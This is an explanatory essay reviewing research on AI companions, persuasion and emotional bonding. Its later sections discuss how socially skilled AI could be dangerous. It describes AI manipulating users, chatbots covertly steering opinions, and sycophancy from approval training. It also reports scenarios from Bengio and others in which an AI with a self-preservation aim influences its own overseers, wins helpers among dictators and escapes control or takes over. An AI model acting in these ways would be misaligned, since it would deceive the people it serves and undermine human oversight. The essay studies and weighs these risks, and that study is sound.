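Guilt didn't explain it either, as we would expect if people had formed no real bond in 15 minutes. De Freitas predicts that such appeals would work better on people who are already attached, because leaving would mean giving up a source of comfort and abandoning someone who seems to need them. Nobody has yet tested this properly. The tactics can also hurt companies, since people who noticed the manipulation were more inclined to stop using the app.

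### Whether companions do people good

Trials of AI companions have found benefit, harm and neither, partly because they compare the AI with different things.

The benefits of AI companions are clearest when they are compared with a solitary activity or with nothing at all. De Freitas summarises experiments in which talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube did, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. The relief returned each day for a week but didn't build up. In a six-week trial, college students with a wellbeing chatbot became less lonely and felt more connected to their university than students without one.

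The benefit was harder to find when the comparison group also had something to do. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) had 183 people either talk to Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day for three weeks. Overall, Replika had no significant effect on their social health or relationships. However, people who saw the chatbot as more humanlike reported larger effects on their relationships. People who wanted company more also tended to see it as more humanlike, but this is only a correlation.

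In a trial that De Freitas describes, texting a human peer every day reduced loneliness more than texting a supportive chatbot. The human pairs had briefly met in person first, which may have helped. But the peer was chosen at random, and could become a friend outside the experiment or introduce the participant to others.

The evidence that AI companions cause harm is mostly about the human contact they replace. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI for about a year and found that sustained companionship predicted less contact with other people, which in turn predicted lower wellbeing. Only 439 of the original 1,182 users completed the second survey. The researchers adjusted for the dropouts, but they couldn't randomly assign people to a year of companionship, so the link may not be causal. Someone who is becoming depressed, for example, may see less of their friends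 and turn to a chatbot as a result.

An experiment by Shi and colleagues with OpenAI provides some support for the worry that AI could replace human company. The 981 participants had short daily conversations with an AI for 28 days. Their preferences shifted towards talking to AI and away from talking to humans, but only when the conversations became personal. This shift doesn't prove that they saw less of their friends.

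There is a good case for AI companionship despite these results. Most of the trials recruited fairly ordinary people, who may not have been very lonely. A housebound widower whose children live abroad would give up little human company by talking to a chatbot, and he might benefit a lot without changing the average in a trial of 2,000 people. Some people also use companions to practise conversations that frighten them, and in one survey 3% of Replika users said the app had helped stop them from killing themselves. We can't know from such reports what would have happened otherwise, but it would be a mistake to ignore them.

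A companion can also be good for someone until the company changes it. When Replika removed erotic role-play in an update, users described the change as a loss, and their writing showed more sadness and signs of poor mental health. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) lists product shutdowns among the risks, along with the lack of any natural endpoint to the relationship. A company can take away thousands of people's companions at once.

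### Whether a one-sided bond is a bond

One objection is that friends care about each other. If an AI feels nothing, it doesn't care about anyone, so a lonely man's nightly conversations with it are a habit rather than a bond.

Friendship has to be mutual, but attachment can be one-sided, as it is for fans of a television host. Replika users expected to mourn losing their chatbot more than losing any other technology the researchers asked about, though less than losing a pet. Such an attachment is real and can affect how people spend their evenings and whom they trust. The working definition of bonding therefore doesn't require mutuality.

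Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues go further and argue that these interactions matter because the user perceives a relationship, and that whether the AI reciprocates is "largely irrelevant". This seems reasonable for predicting how the user will behave, but less convincing as an account of what kind of relationship the user has.

Suppose a woman discovers that her best friend of ten years is an actor paid by a company to befriend her. She enjoyed their evenings together, and she would have stayed happy if she had never found out. Most people would still say she had lacked something important all along. People want to feel that their friends care about them, and they also want it to be true.

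Many users of AI companions aren't deceived in this way. In *Self-Expansion Through AI*, Sahandi and Banks (2026) analysed a survey of 467 people who used AI socially and sorted them into five groups, from those who treated it as a tool to those with an intimate bond. Deep companionship didn't depend on believing that the AI had a mind. Sahandi and Banks regard such bonds as valid experiences rather than mistakes, which seems a fair view of people who know what they are talking to.

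But the same survey suggests that these bonds may lack something. People with closer bonds felt much more cared for and connected within the relationship, but closeness was only weakly associated with how lonely they were in general. The students in Kleinert and colleagues' experiment also felt less close to a partner when they believed it was an AI, even though the replies were the same. They may have missed believing that somebody cared, or just disliked AI.

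Mutual care also has practical effects. A good friend will tell a man that he is drinking too much, and will be pleased when he meets someone new and calls less often. Developers could train an AI to act the same way without giving it any feelings, and Flourish shows that a companion app can at least let people leave. But the user depends on the company to keep the AI acting that way, and the other five apps in the farewell study sold premium extras.

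## Whether the three abilities form one

Using three abilities in the same conversation doesn't make them a single ability. A companion app that sells premium extras has to notice when a user is lonely, keep his affection and persuade him to pay, but these could still be separate abilities, just as good eyesight, a sense of direction and patience are separate in a taxi driver who needs all three.

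Reading, persuading and bonding might belong together for any of three reasons:

- They might rest on a common skill, as sprinting and jumping both depend on strong legs. AIs that are good at one should then tend to be good at the others, even when compared with AIs of the same general ability.
- They might be separate skills that reinforce each other, as drinking and debt can. Experiments should then find that increasing one increases the next.
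- They might share a remedy, as very different bacterial infections respond to antibiotics. A single safeguard should then weaken all three.

### A common skill

Psychologists have tried for about a century to measure social intelligence in humans, with poor results. *Quantifying social performance* explains that researchers largely abandoned the subject less than two decades after taking it up, because of doubts about what the early tests measured. Interest revived in the 1980s, but most measurement has relied on self-ratings, and people with poor social skills may rate themselves highly.

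*Reframing Social and Emotional Development of the Gifted* says the prevailing view was that of David Wechsler, who designed some of the best-known intelligence tests and thought social intelligence was just ordinary intelligence applied to social situations. *Supporting Artificial Social Intelligence With Theory of Mind* says instead that psychologists have widely accepted social intelligence as separable since Thorndike, though they have struggled to define and measure it.

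*A Meta-Analysis of Relationships between Measures of Wisconsin Card Sorting and Intelligence* quotes the psychologist Lee Cronbach, who looked for convergence and divergence before accepting that a test measures a distinct ability. Convergence means that tests of the same ability rank people similarly, and divergence means that tests of different abilities do not. If tests of numerical and verbal reasoning rank pupils almost identically, general reasoning probably explains both rankings.

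Social intelligence correlates only weakly with the abilities it should most resemble. *Are People-Centered Intelligences Psychometrically Distinct from Thing-Centered Intelligences?* combined many earlier studies and found an average correlation of 0.43 between different kinds of intelligence about people, compared with 0.74 between kinds of intelligence about things. Social and emotional intelligence correlated at only 0.23, so each accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other. Social intelligence correlated more strongly with reading and writing ability than with the other people-centred abilities.

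Poor tests may explain some of this. If half the variation in each test's scores were noise, two abilities with a true correlation of 0.46 would appear to correlate at 0.23. But even 0.46 would be a weak basis for treating them as one ability.

The closest thing to a direct test for AI is the Reddit benchmark by Zamani and colleagues. Across 15 model versions, the average score for forecasting beliefs, emotions and intentions has a correlation of about 0.6 with the score for picking the winning reply. This is weak evidence for a common skill, because the correlation depends on the smallest models, which were bad at nearly everything. Without the four entries from models of 12 billion parameters or fewer, it is close to zero.

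Large models that forecast states of mind almost equally well can differ widely in how often they pick the winning reply. Without step-by-step reasoning, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and the largest Qwen model scored 80% and 80.5% on forecasting beliefs, and both scored 75% on intentions. But Qwen picked the winning reply 76% of the time and DeepSeek only 62%.

Eleven entries are too few to rule out a common skill, and the benchmark doesn't measure bonding at all. A better study would test many models on all three abilities and on something unrelated to people, such as coding, and then remove the influence of general ability. For reading ($R$), persuasion ($P$) and general ability ($G$), the correlation that remains is:

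$$r_{RP\cdot G} = \frac{r_{RP} - r_{RG}\,r_{PG}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{RG}^2)(1-r_{PG}^2)}}$$

Suppose reading and persuasion correlate at 0.6. If each also correlates at 0.75 with general ability, the correlation between them falls to only 0.09 after controlling for general ability, and Wechsler's view would fit AI well. If each correlates at 0.5 with general ability, the same adjustment leaves a correlation of 0.47, which would be real evidence of a separate social skill.

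Other evidence suggests that AI can do well at one of these abilities without the others. The reasoning model o3 beat human persuaders in the three-proposal game without finding out what its targets wanted. An AI also seems able to make people feel that it knows them when it has little information about them. Kirk and colleagues found that people given a friendlier AI rated it 13 points out of 100 more personalised to them, even when it had no memory of earlier conversations.

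### The reinforcement loop

Separate skills could still make each other more effective. Suppose a divorced man grows fond of a companion chatbot and tells it that he dreads Sundays. The chatbot infers that he will be low on Sunday evening, so it suggests a paid feature then and describes it as company. He buys it because he trusts the chatbot. If he enjoys the feature, he grows fonder of the chatbot and tells it more.

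How much such a loop matters depends on how much of the original change survives a trip around it. If a fraction $g$ survives each trip, an initial rise in attachment eventually grows by a factor of:

$$1 + g + g^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-g}$$

If each of the four links passes on half of the change it receives, $g$ is $0.5^4$, or about 0.06, and the loop adds only 7% to the original rise. If each passes on 90%, $g$ is about 0.66 and the rise nearly triples. A loop with even one very weak link therefore adds little to the original rise, however strong the other links are.

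**From attachment to disclosure.** In the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, relationship-seeking AI made people only slightly more comfortable sharing personal thoughts. Average comfort across all versions of the AI was already 68 out of 100, so there wasn't much reluctance to overcome. The subject of the conversations mattered more. People assigned to emotional topics were 4 points more comfortable sharing than those assigned to politics after one week, and 9 points more after four. These ratings measure people's willingness to share, not how much they actually shared.

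**From disclosure to tailoring.** Chatbots use what people have told them to tailor their answers. CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from Princeton University, describes a test with 160 American users just before the midterm elections. Each asked the same questions in their own ChatGPT account, twice with memory on and twice with it off. With memory on, the answers leaned towards the user's party by 0.10 standard deviations, mostly through what they emphasised. ChatGPT recommended a vote outright in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice.

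These results are preliminary and the lean is slight. It is also toward what people already believe, which may help a chatbot to be liked, but an AI trying to change someone's vote would have to use the same information to argue against their view.

Most evidence suggests that the link between tailoring and persuasion is weak. Personal information barely helped in the largest study of political persuasion, and Argyle (2025) found that tailored messages weren't much more persuasive than a single generic one. The benefit is also easy to overestimate. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) describes earlier research in which personalisation looked like the most effective strategy in three experiments. A fourth experiment added a group that received unpersonalised answers and found no significant difference.

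Adapting to someone's reactions from moment to moment may persuade them more than tailoring to a profile. Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensed but Not Told*, had 24 people in virtual-reality headsets argue aloud with GPT-4 Turbo about opinions they held. In half the conversations, the model received data on the person's heart rate and pupil size, with instructions to infer their state and adapt its tone. In those conversations, people moved 0.57 points further towards the model's position on a seven-point scale than they did in the others, and they moved towards it in 53% of cases, compared with 26%.

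This is the best evidence here that reading helps persuasion, but it isn't strong. The sample was tiny, and the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.06 to 1.07 points. Wei and colleagues didn't test whether the model read anyone's emotions correctly. When the model had the data, 68% of its replies contained questions, compared with 92% without it, so it may have persuaded people because its replies sounded more confident.

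If people are more easily persuaded by an AI they like, making the AI warmer should make it more persuasive. Yazan and colleagues tested this with 407 people in Britain, using a scenario in which an invented city was planning a flood barrier. Participants read experts' advice to set aside money for the project's risks, then talked to an AI assistant that argued that the experts had exaggerated those risks. The warm version of the assistant added greetings, praise and emojis. A tailored version explained the same arguments in terms of the participant's job, studies or hobbies.

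The plain assistant was the most persuasive. Adding only warmth or only tailoring reduced people's loss of confidence in the experts by about 7 points out of 100, but an assistant with both did about as well as the plain one. Neither feature clearly affected trust or whether people changed their decision about the money. With each version, between 54% and 60% of those who had first approved the money rejected it after talking to the assistant.

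But "Great question" and an emoji create much less of a bond than friendship does. The tailored answers were also about 21 words longer, which may have diluted the arguments. The experiment is good evidence against adding cheerful phrases and emoji to an argument, but it is only weak evidence about a chatbot that someone has confided in for a year.

Research on charitable giving shows a similar gap between liking a chatbot and donating. Wei and colleagues cite experiments in which changing a chatbot's emotional style or personality affected trust and empathy but didn't consistently affect donations. Yazan and colleagues cite a study in which people who found a chatbot warmer donated more, but generous people might rate everyone as warmer.

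An AI also doesn't have to be especially likeable to influence people. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people rated a chatbot that steered their moral judgements and one that didn't as similarly likeable and convincing.

Affection may matter more for personal advice than for public policy. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, relying on the AI included using its information or acting on its advice. Friendliness increased reliance only slightly, but talking about emotional rather than political topics increased it by 8.6 points, and that gap widened over the month. This might be because people had grown closer to the AI, or because advice about sleep is easier to act on than an argument about rail nationalisation.

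**From persuasion back to trust.** In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues had AI models argue for or against conspiracy theories that people were unsure about. People who heard the case for a conspiracy ended up trusting AI more than those who heard the case against it. An AI can therefore gain trust while misleading people. But the loop depends on people growing attached to a particular chatbot, which is different from trusting AI in general.

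Most of these links have some support, but the experiments test them separately, usually among people who barely know the AI. Even if the average effect is small, every link could be strong for a few people.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

The loop would work gradually, through everyday contact, so long experiments are especially useful. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that secretly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used the ordinary chatbot but also had one openly persuasive conversation.

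Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or 1 percentage point on a two-option question about the policy. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Some of the larger effect would probably fade, but if 40% remained after a month, roughly the share Hackenburg and colleagues found for GPT-4o, about 8 points would be left.

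Velez and colleagues make a strong case that survey experiments probably overstate the danger of AI persuasion to democracies, because a chatbot can't force anyone to have an openly persuasive conversation. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) likewise predicts that most people will keep consuming little political news, which would make it hard to produce large, lasting changes in public opinion.

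The result is evidence against the idea that a chatbot can easily transform someone's politics by slipping arguments into ordinary use. It is less informative about how persuasive each covert argument was. If people mentioned the policy only twice in eight weeks, a small effect would mean that the opportunity to persuade them rarely arises. If they mentioned it every day, the chatbot had dozens of chances, and a small effect would suggest that people resist or ignore the arguments.

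Covert influence can be much larger when people ask an AI to help them make a decision. In experiments by Salvi and colleagues, a chatbot that secretly promoted sponsored books nearly tripled how often people chose them. Even experts can be susceptible. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 specialists in cause and effect to analyse data with an AI agent and recommend whether to continue a policy. For each of four choices about the analysis, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent favoured.

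The specialists went with the agent's preference 86% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. When asked afterwards to explain their choices, 77% repeated its arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. The agent argued honestly, and the specialists lost little by agreeing because both options were reasonable, but the coin flips still largely determined how they did the analysis.

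The shoppers and the specialists had no special attachment to the AI, but they had a choice to make and it offered a view. A chatbot's everyday influence may therefore depend more on how many decisions people bring to it than on how long they have used it. A chatbot that helps someone choose a pension could influence them more than one that mentions taxes in passing for years.

The eight-week experiment leaves several possibilities untested. The researchers assigned the chatbot, so the results may not apply to a companion that someone chose and came to love. A few years of contact might have more effect than eight weeks, though it would also give people more time to hear other views. An economic policy is also an unlikely subject for intimate influence. A companion that tried to separate a woman from her sister would have more opportunities, because she might talk about her sister every night.

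### A shared remedy

The safeguards researchers have tested tend to work on one ability at a time. In experiments by Costello and colleagues, telling AI models to give only accurate information made them much worse at promoting conspiracy theories. The same instruction wouldn't do much to limit attachment, since a chatbot can ask a lonely man about his day without saying anything false.

Telling people that they are talking to an AI seems to weaken closeness but not persuasion. Even warning them that the AI will try to persuade them may not make it less persuasive. In *Just the Facts* (2026), an AI that gave this warning reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by 9 points, which was not clearly less than without the warning.

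A remedy for one problem could worsen another. Making a chatbot less friendly should weaken attachment, judging by the trial with adjustable friendliness. But the plain assistant was the most persuasive in the flood-barrier experiment, so a regulator who banned emojis and flattery might make some chatbots more persuasive.

Switching off a chatbot's memory would limit what it can learn about a person over time. But judging by the experiments on memory and personalisation, it might not make the chatbot much less likeable or persuasive.

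A ban on companies using AI companions to sell things would cover all three abilities even if they had nothing in common, because it would restrict what companies can use them for. Fraud law similarly covers both forged cheques and false promises of marriage, although penmanship and charm are different skills.

### One category or three

Romance fraud is the best argument for treating the three abilities as one category. A fraudster spends months winning a widow's affection, learns about her savings and her late husband, and then asks for money for an operation. She would ignore the request if she felt no affection for him, and he might ask for too much or at the wrong time if he didn't know her well. Researchers who tested him in experiments with strangers could find each of his abilities unremarkable and miss what they achieve together.

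This argument holds even if the abilities don't share a cause, and it is stronger if they are unrelated. If they were independent in humans, only one person in a thousand would be in the top tenth for all three. An AI at that level in all three would be unlike almost everyone its users had ever met, even though it wouldn't be superhuman in any single ability. Testing the abilities only separately would show that the AI was good at each, but not that the combination is rare.

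The argument for treating the three abilities as separate is that success at one is weak evidence of success at the others. AI seems to win political arguments mainly by supplying facts, and to make people feel close to it mainly through warmth. Its skill at reading people depends heavily on what it can find out about them. Grouping these abilities together encourages bad inferences, such as treating a victory over champion debaters as evidence that a companion app can control its users. It could also lead a company that fixed its chatbot's false claims to assume it had dealt with users' attachment to the chatbot too.

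Present evidence favors treating the three abilities as separate. They show little sign of a common skill once general ability is taken into account, and the tested remedies don't transfer well between them. The most promising reason to treat them as one is that they may reinforce each other, since experiments have least studied the people most likely to experience this. Researchers could test it with people who have used an AI companion for a year, by randomly choosing whether advice comes from the companion or from an unfamiliar chatbot with the same information about them. If people followed the companion's advice much more often, the bond itself would be making it more persuasive.

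## Why it might be a separate danger

If a woman follows a companion chatbot's bad advice about her pension, most of the harm falls on her. Some people fear that AI with exceptional social ability could do harm on a much larger scale, even if it fell well short of general superintelligence. The argument for this has five premises:

1. Power over the world runs largely through people.
2. An AI with superhuman social ability could direct a great many people, or a few in important positions.
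3. It would not have to be superhuman at anything else.
4. Safeguards built for weapons or hacking would miss it.
5. The other safeguards rely on human judgement, which is what such an AI would influence.

If all five are true, a company could build a very dangerous AI well before it built a general superintelligence, and the company's existing precautions might not stop it.

### Power runs through people

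In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues point out that an AI that escaped human control would still need people. Until robots are as dexterous and common as humans, someone has to supply its electricity and make its chips. Similarly, a dictator who wants to clear a square of protesters needs soldiers who will fire on them. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, notes that this need for cooperation limits how repressive today's autocracies can be, because there is often a point beyond which people refuse to be inhumane.

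The premise may not stay true once machines do the work of soldiers, clerks and electricians, because whoever controls the machines has less need to win people over. Skill at hacking might then be more useful than charm. Amodei also worries about armed drones that a handful of people could operate without anyone else's cooperation. The premise is strongest for the years before capable robots are common.

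### Directing many people or a few

An AI's social ability would be most useful for influencing people at the top of a hierarchy. Bengio and colleagues argue that in a government or company with a strict chain of command, an AI need only influence the leaders, who can then direct everyone below them. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* adds that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the plotters could stop other forces from intervening.

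But many people already try to influence leaders. *Slightly super persuasion will do* describes the view that the market for power is mostly efficient, meaning that ambitious people have already taken the easy opportunities and will resist a newcomer. A president who suddenly adopted strange policies would face ministers, generals and rivals with their own reasons to object. Dictators have overcome such resistance, but they also had parties, money and armed followers, so it is hard to know how much of their success came from persuasion.

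The premise that an AI could control large numbers of people or direct heads of government has the least evidence of the five. Amodei thinks that much more powerful models, involved in people's lives for months or years, could probably brainwash many or even most of them into any ideology. He points to "AI psychosis", in which people develop delusions while talking to chatbots, and to "AI girlfriends". These cases suggest that chatbots can powerfully affect some people, but not that most people are susceptible. In the eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues, covert argument moved opinion on an economic policy by one percentage point. This doesn't refute Amodei, who has far more capable systems in mind, but nobody has observed the effect he predicts in most people. Nobody has tested whether an AI can direct heads of government either.

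### Needing no other superhuman ability

Many powerful people have been ordinary at almost everything except dealing with others. They found the engineers, generals and accountants they needed, and an AI might do the same. Strong persuasion might also arrive before skilled planning. *Risks from AI persuasion*, an essay from the GPT-3 era, points out that a persuasive conversation lasts minutes or hours and quickly shows whether it is working, so training an AI to hold one is much easier than training it to act in the world over years. Even so, the essay gave only a 15% chance that very strong persuasion would be possible at least a year before long-range strategic planning, and it called its numbers "very made-up".

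Bengio and colleagues expect any AI plan for taking control of humanity to be long and complex, and they think narrow AIs are unlikely to have the general knowledge needed to escape human control. The imagined takeover in TakeoverBench's *AI takes over using persuasion and manipulation* also combines long-range planning with communication and social engineering (tricking people into giving away access or information).

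AI may also become more persuasive as its other abilities improve. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) describes an experiment in which language models tried to change the vote of another model, o4-mini, which played a voter. Nearly all succeeded more than half the time, and the more capable models were clearly more persuasive. This is only weak evidence about people, since o4-mini may be swayed by arguments that a real voter would ignore. Even if the trend holds for people, an AI could become more persuasive than the best human persuaders while still planning worse than a competent general.

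A human partner could make up for an AI's poor planning. A government that wants to stay in power already has strategists, spies and police, and may lack only the ability to win over its citizens. The premise is therefore plausible for an AI that people use as a tool, but doubtful for one that has to plan its own rise to power.

### Safeguards that look for something else

A company can train a filter to recognise instructions for making a virus or code for breaking into a bank, but harmful persuasion is harder to catch because it may look just like a harmless message. Such a filter would find nothing wrong with a courteous, accurate letter urging a health minister to cancel a contract. Whether the letter does harm depends on who is behind it, what it leaves out, and how many similar letters other officials are receiving.

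Tests for persuasion can also measure the wrong thing. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, criticise OpenAI for judging the political persuasiveness of its o1 model mainly by how persuasive people thought its messages were. People are poor judges of this, so such a test could make a persuasive model look harmless, or the reverse.

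Developers can do better, and the tests with the simulated voter show that some are trying. Some precautions also work whatever the danger is. Good security stops thieves from copying a model, whether they want it for hacking or propaganda, and a company can close the account of a customer who runs thousands of fake correspondents. Developers and governments could therefore close the gap that the premise describes, and existing laws and company policies may already cover part of it.

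### Judgement as the target

Unlike a stolen missile, a persuasive AI could influence the voters, journalists, judges and regulators who would normally notice a problem and respond to it. It could also influence the people who oversee it, which is one reason *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, calls AI influence on people "foundational" to many other threats.

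Highly persuasive AI could damage the judgement even of people it hadn't misled. *The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI*, a philosophy paper, considers AI that is far more persuasive than humans but not reliably truthful. Suppose a woman finds 80% of arguments for true conclusions convincing, and 20% of arguments for false ones. If she starts out undecided about a claim and an argument convinces her, the claim is 80% likely to be true. Now suppose an AI argues so well that the two figures rise to 95% and 90%. Bayes' rule gives:

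$$P(\text{true}\mid\text{convinced}) = \frac{0.95 \times 0.5}{0.95 \times 0.5 + 0.90 \times 0.5} \approx 51\%$$

The fact that she is convinced is now almost no evidence that the claim is true. The argument she has just read may be sound, but she can't tell it from an unsound one. Philosophers call this undercutting defeat, because it removes her reason for believing the claim without showing that the claim is false. Someone looking at a wall that appears red is in the same position after learning that the room has red lighting.

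A listener can check a claim in ways that don't depend on how convincing it sounds. An engineer can test a bridge with a heavy load, and a court can make both sides disclose their documents. Political claims are harder to check this way, since nobody can run an economy twice to see whether a tax cut worked. If people protected themselves by distrusting every argument, they would reject the good ones too.

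### An AI that wins human helpers

The five premises describe what an AI could do, but something also has to steer it towards harm. Bengio and colleagues focus on a scenario in which the AI steers itself, because training has left it with aims that conflict with people's, such as keeping itself running. It might then offer a dictator technological or political advantages in return for help, and encourage governments to build more data centres and robots and to regulate AI less. Bengio and colleagues cite an argument that autocracies would be more likely to make such mistakes, because they lack certain checks and balances.

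They also suggest that a superintelligent AI might discover forms of manipulation that people aren't prepared for, just as Go programs found strategies the best human players had never imagined. But an AI can't practise on people as freely as a Go program practises against itself. Some of its attempts would fail, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that each one risks exposing part of the plan.

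The scenario also depends on AIs having such aims. Amodei considers this a real risk, but denies that general arguments about training show that it is inevitable or even probable.

A commenter on *Slightly super persuasion will do* asks what an AI would do with its power if it still needed people to run everything, and how the result would differ from a company head imposing a set of values on everyone. The reply is that the AI would speed up the spread of robots until they could run civilisation, and then take over. If that is right, winning people over is only the first stage, and the worst harm comes once the AI has other powerful abilities. The danger would then be less separate from the danger of general superintelligence than it first appears.

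### A monopoly on persuasion

People could also direct an AI's influence over others. Forethought argues that exclusive access to advanced AI could help a small group seize power by improving its political strategy and propaganda and by finding legal weaknesses in constitutional safeguards. Amodei imagines a "virtual Bismarck" that advises a leader on diplomacy and war. He worries most about the Chinese Communist Party, followed by democracies that are competitive in AI, other non-democratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies. Hackenburg and colleagues argue more generally that influence could flow to those who can most easily obtain and use the best systems, and that these may well be the people who already have the most resources.

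A monopoly could be harmful even if the AI were no more persuasive than a good human. McKenna starts from research suggesting that AI is roughly as persuasive as people in many contexts, but still worries that a few powerful actors could dominate the "marketplace of arguments", the stock of arguments people use to discuss moral and political questions (*Sophistry on steroids?*, 2025). For example, citizens who hear only the government's case can't compare it with a better one.

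A monopoly on persuasive skill would be hard to keep, since researchers have already trained a small downloadable model to persuade about as well as an older version of GPT-4o. Controlling the channels is easier, because a government that runs the phone networks and broadcasters can block its rivals' chatbots however good they are.

### Suppliers who choose what to argue

If both parties in an election rent the same chatbot, neither gains an advantage, but the company that supplies it has power over both, as Hackenburg and colleagues point out. The company could make the chatbot slightly less helpful to one party, or stop it from arguing for a policy that would raise the company's taxes.

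Suppliers also talk to the public directly. Amodei, who heads an AI company himself, warns that such companies could use their products to brainwash users. A much weaker effect might still matter. If a supplier shifted opinion on a policy by one percentage point, the shift that eight weeks of covert argument achieved, it would change the answers of 500,000 people out of 50 million. That could decide a close referendum, though changing a vote is probably harder than changing a survey answer.

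A supplier can have this influence without a political plan, because it has to decide whether its chatbot will write the case for rent control or against a vaccine mandate. *Risks from AI persuasion* warns that even a careful attempt to make AI truthful could lock in existing biases and assumptions. Outsiders can detect some of this bias by putting the same questions to several chatbots, and unhappy users can switch to another. These checks work less well for an AI companion, because its conversations are private and its user may not want to leave.

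### Gradual dependence

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose influence without a sudden takeover. As AI replaces human work and thought in the economy, culture and government, it could weaken voting, consumer choice and other ways people control these systems. For example, shoppers can punish a company with a boycott only if it still depends on their spending.

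People might also stop using their own judgement. *AI-Powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation* (2026) predicts that many users will defer blindly to assistants that seem much cleverer than them. When an assistant is right about things its user can check, such as train times and recipes, the user comes to trust it on questions they can't check. Eventually they may let it choose which news they read.

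Harm can occur without anyone intending it, because training chatbots on users' approval tends to make them sycophantic. *Risks from AI persuasion* describes an extreme scenario in which people fear that someone else's AI will manipulate their children, so they let them hear only from sources that share the family's ideology, until different groups can hardly cooperate. The essay also acknowledges that most past fears about a decline in public reasoning seem to have been wrong.

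Deferring to a better judge is often sensible, as when a patient follows a doctor's advice. It becomes dangerous when so many people defer that nobody is left who would notice if the advice went wrong.

### Needing one another less

*Superintelligence and the Decline of Human Interdependence*, based on a short speech to a general audience, argues that AI will gradually reduce people's dependence on one another. It predicts that AI's most significant effects will come from "superintelligent tools that serve human interests too well" rather than from superintelligent agents that threaten human survival.

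Dependence gives people a reason to treat each other well. A man who quarrels with his neighbour will probably make up with her if he relies on her for company and lifts to the hospital. If he has a companion chatbot and a self-driving car, he has less reason to. Employers who need staff and rulers who need soldiers also have to give some weight to what those people want. If AI supplies the company, labour and obedience instead, this reason to compromise weakens, even though the AI has only done what its users asked.

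Needing people less can also be good. A wife who depends on a violent husband for money would be much better off if she didn't. The speech also calls its own story speculative. In the best evidence so far, long-term use of AI companions predicted less contact with other people, but that link may not be causal.

Declining interdependence seems more likely than a takeover by a hostile AI, because it requires only useful products and willing customers. A takeover would be worse and harder to reverse, so it is reasonable to worry about both. The loss of interdependence is most serious where it involves political power, because while people who miss their neighbours can still visit them, citizens whom a government no longer needs may have lost their means of objecting.

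### What each route requires

*Risks from AI persuasion* defines three kinds of persuasive AI that help in comparing these routes:

- A **highly competent persuader** talks to people who know that it may be lying. About half of them come away trusting it more than any other source, at least for a few days.
- A **companion** forms an emotional bond with about half its users over some months, and influences their opinions as a fairly charismatic and opinionated partner would.
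- An **assistant** becomes the adviser that about half its users consider more reliable than their friends, and they let it filter the information they receive.

The table uses these where they fit. The entries are judgements, since nobody has measured what any of the routes would take.

| Route | Reading | Persuading | Bonding | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI with its own aims wins helpers | As good as the best humans, because its targets may hide things | Better than the best humans, perhaps a highly competent persuader | Enough to earn trust over months | Aims that conflict with people's, long-range planning and secrecy |
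| A government, company or party has a monopoly | Ordinary | As good as a skilled human | Helpful but not essential | Sole access to the AI or control of the channels, and weak courts and press |
| A supplier chooses what its models argue for | Ordinary | A slight effect on each person | Helpful for keeping users | A very large number of users |
| People gradually become dependent | Ordinary | Assistant | Companion, if it is to replace human ties | Years of use |

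Only the first route seems to need social superintelligence. The others could happen with AI that is no better with people than a capable human, if it is cheap and widely used. Greater skill would make each of them worse. This is another reason not to wait for social superintelligence before worrying.

*Risks from AI persuasion* also leaves open whether persuasion is best treated as a separate threat. Its guess is that persuasion on its own is about a tenth as large a threat as AIs that pursue the wrong aims, but that persuasion across society would play a significant part in about a quarter of the catastrophes such AIs might cause.

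### What stands in the way

A persuader has to get people's attention before it can change their minds, and most experiments skip this step by paying people to take part. Chen and colleagues tried to account for it. In one experiment, a conversation with Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college fees by about 13 percentage points, and a three-minute video of a teacher worked about as well. They estimated that chatbots would cost a campaign $48 to $74 per voter persuaded, including the cost of getting people to talk to them, compared with $100 for traditional methods, although traditional methods were much easier to expand.

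Newer models have beaten human persuaders, but they can only persuade people who talk to them. Suppose an advertisement persuades 1% of the 10 million people who see it, while a chatbot persuades 10% of the 200,000 who agree to talk to it. The advertisement persuades 100,000 people and the chatbot 20,000. Even if the chatbot became twice as persuasive, it would reach only 40,000. This is reassuring about outsiders such as foreign propagandists, but not about the companies whose chatbots people already use every day.

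Rival AIs might argue against each other, as opposing barristers do. One commenter on *Slightly super persuasion will do* expects that if AI made everyone persuasive, more people would compete for influence and power would be spread more evenly. Amodei thinks the only effective defence is a comparably powerful AI, but fears whoever is ahead could use their AI to build better ones and extend their lead. Even a balance of power between countries wouldn't protect citizens from their own governments. A rival AI also has to reach the person being persuaded, and it may have no access to a private conversation between a user and an AI companion.

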